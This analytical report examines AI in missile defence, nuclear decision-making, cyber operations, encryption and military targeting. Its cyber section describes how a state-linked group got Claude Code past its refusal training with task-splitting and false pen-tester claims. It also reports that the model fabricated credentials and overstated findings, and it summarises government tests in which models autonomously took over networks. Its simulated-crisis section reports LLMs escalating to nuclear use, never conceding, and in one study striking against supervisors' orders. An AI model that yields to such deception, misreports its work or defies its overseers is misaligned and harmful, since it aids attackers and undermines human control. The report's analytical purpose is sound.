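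According to the GAO, a satellite in low orbit can watch a given area for only about 10 minutes, and its speed over the ground makes it harder to separate a missile from sunlit clouds, fires and other clutter. Some of the planned satellites carry wide-angle sensors that search without a cue. Others carry sensors that track more accurately but have a narrower view and need a cue for where to look. A trained neural network is well suited to separating a dim moving spot from moving clutter, and it has to run on the satellite's own processor.

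A warhead is hardest to identify in the middle of its flight, above the atmosphere, where there is no air to slow a light balloon and it travels along the same path as a heavy warhead. If 20 missiles each release one warhead and nine decoys, a defender who cannot tell them apart needs at least 200 interceptors. A classifier that flags 95% of warheads and 10% of decoys, using differences in temperature, spin and wobble, would reduce this to 37, but would miss one warhead on average. The enemy can undo much of this gain by putting the real warhead inside a balloon too, and the defender may not see the actual decoys until the attack.

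Assigning interceptors is mostly a matter of calculation. If each interceptor destroys its target half the time, two give a 75% chance of destroying it and four give 94%. Software can send each interceptor where it prevents the most expected damage. Suppose one warhead would do 8 units of damage and another would do 1. The first three interceptors should all go to the more dangerous warhead, where they save 4, 2 and 1 units, because the first shot at the other warhead would save only half a unit. A computer can solve this problem in well under a second. Getting accurate inputs is harder, especially knowing which objects are warheads.

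### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a missile shield for the whole United States in January 2025, and the Pentagon calls it Golden Dome. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, described it as "layered, integrated, and automated" (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). Its most ambitious part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, some of which would hit missiles while their engines are still burning, before they can release decoys.

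That plan needs a very large fleet, because satellites in low orbit spend most of their time too far from the launch site to intercept a missile. Suppose a missile burns for four minutes, and detecting it and deciding to respond take the first minute. An interceptor that averages 5 kilometres a second can then reach 900 kilometres, which covers about 1/200 of the Earth's surface. If the interceptors are spread evenly, 200 must be in orbit for each one within reach, so stopping ten missiles launched together would take about 2,000. This estimate is consistent with Scoles (2026). *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* also notes that the constellation does not yet exist.

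If software halved the minute spent on detection and decision, each interceptor could reach 1,050 kilometres and the fleet would shrink by about a quarter. This would save billions of dollars, but 30 seconds is not enough time for a person to question the sensor data. A mistaken interceptor launch is less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, since an interceptor fired into empty space kills nobody, although firing at another country's satellite launch could start a crisis.

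In September 2026 Guetlein set a more modest goal for the first stage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). By 2028 the Pentagon would combine existing systems to stop a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation", and new technologies would follow by 2035. Twelve companies passed ground tests of parts of the orbital interceptor system, such as moving data from sensors to interceptors. Flight tests begin in 2027. A test against a missile in flight should follow in 2029, with purchases possible from 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

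There is little evidence about how well the software works. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November 2026 that the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests, but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) found that few details of the tests were available. The cost is also unclear. Guetlein estimates $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out the president's order in full. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems, and the Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings. Guetlein warned in August that the programme was at risk unless Congress agreed on how to fund it.

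The tracking satellites are also late. The Space Development Agency, the Pentagon office that buys them, plans at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit. Each lasts about five years, so the agency would have to replace 60 to 100 a year indefinitely. In January 2026 the GAO found that the agency overestimated how ready some technologies were and awarded new contracts every two years regardless of how the earlier satellites performed. The agency later resumed delayed launches, and Congress was considering folding it into the Space Force, according to Novelly (2026), *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*.

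By 10 October the agency had 84 of the 154 satellites in its first operational batch in orbit, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. The full batch will have 126 satellites that relay data and 28 that track missiles. The 84 went up in four launches of 21, which fits the relay group and implies that none of the trackers had yet launched. The agency expects a first usable capability from 2027.

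### Russian, Chinese and Israeli systems

Russia combines warning satellites with large ground radars, and keeps interceptors around Moscow. In May 2024, during a conventional war, a Ukrainian drone attack damaged one of the radars Russia uses to detect a nuclear attack, near Armavir in southern Russia. Losing sensors leaves a state with fewer ways to check whether an alarm is false.

China is building a warning network with Russian help, which President Putin announced in October 2019. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Such fast warning could let China fire its missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. That would make its forces harder to disarm but leave its leaders less time to discover a mistake.

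Israel has used its defences far more than the others. Iron Dome, which handles short-range rockets, saves interceptors by calculating where each rocket will land and ignoring those heading for open ground. David's Sling and Arrow deal with larger missiles. Israel said that it and its partners had stopped 99% of the more than 300 drones and missiles that Iran launched in April 2024. That October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles, and satellite photographs later showed dozens of impacts at the Nevatim air base. Many of the weapons in April were slow drones, so the 99% figure is a poor guide to how well defences would work against fast ballistic missiles. Neither attack involved nuclear warheads, and a single miss would matter far more in one that did.

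### Does better sensing make a disarming strike feasible?

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting missiles in reinforced silos), concealing them and having many of them. Lieber and Press argue that weapons are now accurate enough to destroy hardened targets, that sensors are making concealed weapons easier to find, and that arms cuts have left fewer weapons to destroy. They conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

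Their best-supported figures are on accuracy. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and 20 in 2017. Firing two at each in 2017 would have left about two, if the warheads fail independently. Attackers used to avoid sending several warheads at one silo, because the explosion from a near miss could destroy the next incoming warhead. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that greater accuracy removes most of this problem and that accurate low-yield warheads can explode high enough to avoid fallout. A president might then expect far fewer civilian deaths and find a first strike more tempting in a crisis.

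Even so, the chance that two warheads per silo would destroy all 200 missiles is only 13%. Three per silo would raise it to 82% but require 600 warheads. AI does little for this part of the attack, since the attacker already knows where the silos are.

The argument about sensors is weaker. Lieber and Press concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge". They point to better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing, and they analysed how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. Ludvik notes that they admit in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China, and that their evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War because current capabilities are secret. He accepts the trend but thinks readers could overestimate how vulnerable these forces are.

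Ludvik notes that great powers have several times considered destroying a small rival's nuclear weapons, but none of those crises ended in a strike. Alliances, norms, geography and fear of conventional retaliation all held them back. Technical feasibility is necessary for a disarming strike, but it has never been enough to cause one.

The policy analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end mutual deterrence. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying almost every weapon on the first attempt, without any rehearsal against the real target. The 36% and 13% above show how demanding this standard is. Their argument is less reassuring for a state like North Korea, which has a small arsenal and territory, than for Russia.

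Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had produced no breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that this should be little comfort, because a state that made such a breakthrough would keep it secret. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, so that one discovery could not defeat them all, and acknowledge that this could start an arms race. Lieber and Press also expect arms races, and warn in their brief that counterforce may push rivals to deploy their weapons in more dangerous ways.

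### False alarms and the time to decide

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

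The arithmetic for the launcher search also applies to Petrov's reasoning. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Then 99% of its alarms are false, even though it rarely errs. If an independent sensor confirms one false alarm in 100, half of the confirmed alarms are real. Petrov also had information about how a war would probably start, which a classifier scoring only flashes of light would lack. A network trained to recognise launches might have rejected the reflections, but only if its training data included that rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

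A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and ground radars can't confirm the attack until it rises above their horizon, roughly halfway through the flight. A missile from a submarine near the coast may arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. Satellites in low orbit could provide an independent check earlier, and software that sorts their data quickly could give leaders more time to think. Leaders would lose that extra time if their government used it to promise a faster launch.

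At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers that decision but not software that raises the alarm, filters the evidence or ranks a leader's options. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's plan for joint command and control, which relies on AI to organise incoming information faster, includes an effort to integrate nuclear command and communications.

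Such a promise is hard to check. Inspectors could distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 by counting neutrons, but according to Fujimoto and Benz, no comparable method exists for AI systems. An inspector who watched an officer press a button would learn little about whether the officer had a realistic chance to disagree with the software. General conditions for verification are also poor, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

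### Simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave when they make the decisions. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move, then announced an intention and privately chose an action that did not have to match it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a random "accident" sometimes replaced a choice with a more violent one.

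In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne defines as tactical nuclear use, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating choices that GPT-5.2 had made. Across about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

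Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It lost all four of its open-ended games, in which it usually held back, but won six of eight games with a fixed end, and in every one of those it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold. This matters when decision times are short, because a model that seems restrained in tests without a deadline may behave differently under one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

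To reach the 95% figure, Payne counted any choice at or above a certain rung of the ladder. Those rungs include threats as well as strikes, so some of the games may have involved only threats. The games also rewarded winning. Every game produced a winner, and some prompts told the leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne did not test human players in the same games, so the results cannot show whether people would have done better.

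Payne describes a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in the same simulated US–China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested tended to escalate, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models. Some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

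Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more likely danger comes from using them as advisers. An officer with ten minutes to brief a president might ask a model to summarise the evidence and list the options. If the model leaves out concessions, the president may not consider them.

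## Cyber tools

A language model can do much of the work of a cyber operation itself, because the work consists of reading text, writing code and running commands on computers, whereas in a nuclear crisis it would probably serve as an adviser. Ladish and Heim suggested that code-writing models might serve as hacking tools. Three years later, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding product to break into organisations abroad.

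### The stages of an intrusion

Spy services usually break into networks to read what is on them, and sometimes to prepare to disrupt them later. They begin with reconnaissance, in which hackers list the computers the target exposes to the internet, work out what software each one runs, and look for employees they could trick into revealing a password. A language model can do this for many targets at once and can write the messages used to trick employees. In an assessment of the threat up to 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI was already helping attackers with both tasks.

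Next, hackers look for a flaw, an error that lets an outsider make software do something its owner did not intend. The maker has published a fix for most known flaws, so hackers look for a target that has not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw the maker does not know about, so no fix exists. Older automated tools find flaws by feeding a program random input until it crashes. A language model can also read the code, identify where a check might be missing, and write an input to test for the flaw. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic says the model can turn zero-days into working attacks.

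Many software flaws only crash a program. To take control of a machine through a flaw, hackers need code called an exploit, and the protections in modern operating systems often force them to combine several flaws. Governments separately test whether AI models can build exploits. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that British and American officials assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026 on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete exploit from it.

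The first computer the hackers enter rarely holds the secrets they want, so they collect passwords and digital keys from it, try them on other machines and work towards an administrator's account. They also leave themselves a way back in, in case the owner fixes the original flaw. Much of this is tedious. For example, fifty stolen passwords and 200 machines make 10,000 combinations, but an AI model can test the likely ones and record what each password opened.

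Finally, the hackers decide what is worth taking and copy it out without setting off an alarm. A spy service used to need analysts and linguists to read through a stolen database, but a model can now sort the files before anyone looks at them.

### The Chinese campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

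Human operators chose the targets. The framework they had built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate by themselves and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but these two deceptions got past that training.

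Claude then mapped the networks, found and tested flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data. It also documented its progress so that the operators could resume after a break. Evidence suggests that the operators later handed their access to other teams. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorise the use of stolen credentials and decide what data to take.

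Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, judging by the pace, number and pattern of its requests. This estimate measures activity and gives no extra weight to decisions such as the choice of targets. Anthropic's two worked examples are more informative. In one, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person reviewed the results for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, it spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the review took 5 to 20 minutes. At these ratios, one operator who did nothing else could supervise roughly 20 to 25 intrusions at once. Because skilled hackers are scarce, this may matter more to a spy service than the speed of any single attack.

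Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about 15% of the targets if a handful means four or five. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because of its sustained activity, and banned the accounts over the following ten days. A service that ran a model on its own computers would not risk being detected and banned by the model's developer.

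The hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, standard security-testing tools, and most of the code they wrote themselves connected those tools to the model. Anthropic attributed the hacking to the Chinese state but named no victims and published no evidence for the attribution, so outsiders cannot check it.

### DARPA's challenge as a baseline

A month before Anthropic detected the campaign, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. Seven finalist teams had built systems that combined language models with older analysis tools. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems had to find and repair them without human help.

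DARPA announced that the teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the teams found 54 flaws across 63 challenges and patched 43 of them. DARPA's percentages are therefore out of 63, and the teams patched 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA's slides from the day, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, use 70 known flaws as the total, which lowers the results to 77% and 61%.

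Each successful task, such as proving that a flaw exists or repairing it, cost about $152 on average. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. They found 72 distinct flaws, including 18 that nobody had planted, at a cost of about $5,000 per flaw. The cost per flaw is higher than the cost per task because several teams found the same flaws and one flaw could yield several tasks. In a follow-up that ended in March 2026, the finalists found 83 more flaws in real software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

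The contest was easier than an intrusion in that the systems had the programs' source code and did not have to get into anyone's network or avoid notice.

### Government tests in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks, partly through capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached 71.4%, according to The Decoder, so the ability was not limited to one company's models.

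Those tasks test one skill at a time. To test whole operations, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos finished in six of ten attempts and also took over Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten.

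When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. If every step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, a model completes all 32 with probability p³². A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only 3% of its attempts. At 96.3% it finishes 30%, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%. In practice, the steps are not equally likely to succeed. The formula predicts that a model with a 30% success rate would complete 18 steps on average, but Mythos completed 22, which suggests that its failures came late in the attack.

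AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and advice from the NCSC. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers. The designers planted no route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the research network in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

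Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had only the objective, so they formed hypotheses about the services they encountered, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

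| Test | Task | Best result | Cost or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2025 | Find planted flaws in source code | 54 of 63 | About $152 per successful task |
| AISI expert tasks, April 2026 | Exploit one weakness at a time | 73% | Up to 50 million tokens (word fragments) per run |
| The Last Ones, April–May 2026 | Take over a weakly defended network | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens per run in April |
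| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Take over a hardened network | 12 of 12 | $168 per median run |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to this network, and the test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. No human or AI team was watching for intruders. The designers switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords.

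According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and a human expert steering the model or a larger budget could improve them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help, but warned that the test does not prove they could reliably breach any hardened organisation.

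### What remains hard

Avoiding detection is the clearest weakness. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, measured evasion separately in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although GPT-6 Astra was much better at the rest of the work. A spy service that wants to stay inside a network for years needs this skill most, because one mistake can reveal the intrusion and let the network's owner remove every foothold at once.

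Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, whereas AISI reports that it took over a hardened network every time. Part of the difference may come from how each organisation defines "hardened". Zero Energy's software lacked the latest updates, and its models began with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain. Together, the results suggest that the model is dangerous to a well-run network with a few gaps, but much less dangerous to one without any.

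Attacks on machinery are also difficult because shutting down a power station, whether safely or destructively, requires knowledge of that particular plant. Results on Cooling Tower show some progress, but it is only one simulated site. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI lists these attacks among the areas where human attackers may still add value, along with niche skills and the recruitment of insiders.

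These limits may not last long. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the two estimated rates, the length of a feasible task would grow by a factor of 2.8 or 5.9 in a year.

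### Evidence from Russia, Israel and the United States

The best evidence of Russian use comes from Russia's opponents. In July 2025 Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug, which sent requests over the internet to Qwen, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands that came back. The commands collected documents and information about the infected computer. CERT-UA attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence. An ordinary script could have done the same job, so the case is better evidence of Russian interest than of a new ability.

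In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the same Russian group had used language models to research satellite communications and radar. The malware index Malpedia lists 37 groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, but the code names do not show which of them work for a state.

The public record on Israeli and American cyber operations mostly concerns skills that predate language models. Journalists attribute Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, to both countries, though neither has officially acknowledged it. There is little public evidence that either government has used a frontier model in an attack, but this is only weak evidence that they do not. Most accounts of misuse come from American companies that monitor their own customers, and those companies have no reason to publish what a government client does under contract.

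American officials have been more open about measuring the technology. The government gave federal agencies until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of frontier models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

### Attackers, defenders and the rush to patch

The same ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Defenders can use AI to strengthen systems before an attack, to spot and investigate intruders, and to automate the response, according to AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. They also have some advantages over attackers, since a software company can run a model on its source code before it releases a product, and a network's owner can watch every machine in it.

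Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and its maker uses AI to find and fix 86 of them, the same share as in DARPA's contest. An attacker with a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining 14 has a 77% chance of finding at least one. Fixing most flaws therefore gives limited protection against an attacker who needs only one.

This calculation assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If they use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a software maker who searches first will fix most of what the attacker would have found. Early access is therefore valuable to defenders, and Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted organisations. A state would also want a model better than its target's, because the flaws that only the better model can find are still unfixed.

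A fix only protects the systems it is installed on. DARPA's finalists took an average of 45 minutes to patch a flaw, but an organisation still has to test the new version and put it on thousands of machines. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. An organisation that takes a week to update is safe from the exploit if building it from that comparison takes two weeks, but is exposed for almost seven days if a model can build it in five hours.

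The UK's NCSC warned in May 2026 of a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old software errors, according to OECD's *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (2026). By December it advised fixing flaws within hours and taking offline any internet-facing system that its owner cannot scan, patch or monitor. Patching quickly also carries risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Armed forces find fast patching especially hard because they keep ships and aircraft for decades and have to test changes to the software that runs them.

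In a later assessment that looks ahead to 2027, the NCSC expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. Attackers need little money to search for the weaker systems. If a run against one network costs $168 and one run in 50 succeeds, each breach costs $8,400 on average.

The Jakarta Post reported that AI-assisted hackers recently attacked the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it did not name the attackers. For now, attackers probably have the advantage on neglected networks and defenders on well-run ones. A state's most valuable secrets should be on well-run networks, but its suppliers, hospitals and local governments often have neglected ones.

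### Secret attacks on encryption

Encryption protects data even after a thief has copied it, so a way to break it would be worth more to a spy service than any single intrusion. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which secure much of the internet, each rely on a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. A large quantum computer could, so governments are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

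Anthropic has published several AI-discovered attacks on cryptographic schemes, none of which threatens a system in use. In July 2026 Mythos found improved attacks on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic said the HAWK attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. On 30 November the company described a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. The attack would need at least a 302-digit number of operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

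Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other agencies made a more serious disclosure. They said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA nevertheless told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

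Britain's NCSC confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's published work. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, and that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not say which algorithms it affects or whether it requires a quantum computer (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security".

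Unofficial accounts go further. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic both made unpublished findings, and that Google and Mozilla announced a move away from P-256, a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him. When asked what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography", according to Gongora in *Digital security*. His advice is consistent with the browser makers' decision, but he might have given it as a precaution, without knowing that both systems are weak.

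States have reason to act before anyone can use such an attack, because their rivals can store encrypted messages now and read them later. According to an inequality by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, messages are at risk if x + y > z, where x is the number of years they must stay secret, y is the number of years until their owner switches to safer encryption, and z is the number of years until an enemy can break the old kind. Suppose a foreign ministry wants its cables to stay secret for 25 years and switches at the end of 2030, the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems. Its last vulnerable cables would be exposed if an enemy could break the old encryption before the end of 2055. A mathematical shortcut found by AI would reduce z by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

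Breaking encryption can also help hackers get in. Computers use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its real maker. Someone who could forge those signatures could deliver malware disguised as a genuine update, without needing a flaw in the program itself.

A code-breaking method is most valuable to a spy service while its targets don't know about it. The American warning gave up some of that advantage to protect American networks, but the agencies withheld the details that would let others repeat the work. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies expect such AI abilities to spread to criminals and American adversaries. Theft would be a quicker route, because a thief with a written method would not need the model that found it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises the possibility that the discoveries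 could be stolen from the companies that made them.

### Why the commercial model is nearly the weapon

Besides AI, strike drones and submarine hunters need aircraft, sensors or navies' own recordings. In cyber operations, the product that a company sells to programmers can already read code, find errors, write programs and operate a computer. GTG-1002 added a framework and free tools to Claude Code, and general-purpose models took over Zero Energy. According to The Decoder, AISI regards the abilities it first saw in Mythos as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. A company that improves its programming assistant will therefore probably make it better at hacking too, even without intending to.

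Models are also easier to train for cyber operations than for other military uses, such as submarine detection, because testing them is easier. A model can make thousands of attempts a day on a simulated network, and each attempt has a clear result, such as whether the model obtained the administrator's password.

The product is still not a complete weapon. An intelligence service has to choose its targets, gain initial access, hide its infrastructure and judge what the stolen data is worth. Zero Energy tested none of these steps fully. But states already have people and organisations for such work, and they gain most from a model that removes the shortage of skilled hackers.

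The main barriers to using a commercial model as a weapon are the company's safeguards, its monitoring of accounts and its power to cut off a customer. GTG-1002 got past the safeguards for a time before the company detected it and cut it off. None of these barriers constrains a state that runs the model on its own chips, whether it stole the weights or downloaded an open-weight model. Haigh, citing AISI, put open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier and expected some to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

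## Intelligence analysis and target selection

A model that sorts stolen files for a spy service can also sort data from an army's own sensors. Armies need this because they collect far more data than their analysts can examine. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

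A decision-support system is software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or actions to a human. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. US forces used it heavily against Iran in 2026. Israel used two related systems, the Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza.

### How Maven turns data into a strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use software to analyse drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

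Maven first combines data from many sources on a single map. Many sensors produce data in incompatible formats, and analysts previously sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Maven's inputs include satellite images, radar, drone video and intercepted communications. In 2024 US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources.

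Neural networks then scan the images and video for military objects and mark each possible target on the screen with a yellow box. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and places that US forces must not strike. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, reported that the training data contained at least 4 million images labelled by people. Analysts can confirm or correct each label.

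The next step, fusion, is to work out which detections belong to the same object. A radar may register a vehicle at a crossroads, a drone may film a truck there two minutes later, and an aircraft may pick up a military radio signal from the same block. If all three detections come from one missile launcher, the case for a strike is much stronger. But if the signal came from a launcher one street away, combining it with the other two detections makes an ordinary truck look like a target.

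*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that users can ask the system for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. The ranking method is not public. Any such method has to weigh a target's value against its urgency, since a launcher may be moved within the hour while a more valuable bunker will still be there next week.

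For each target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one and can send the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems. After a strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

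People still approve the strikes, a process that traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven is now used between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If so, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, however much of the preparation it does.

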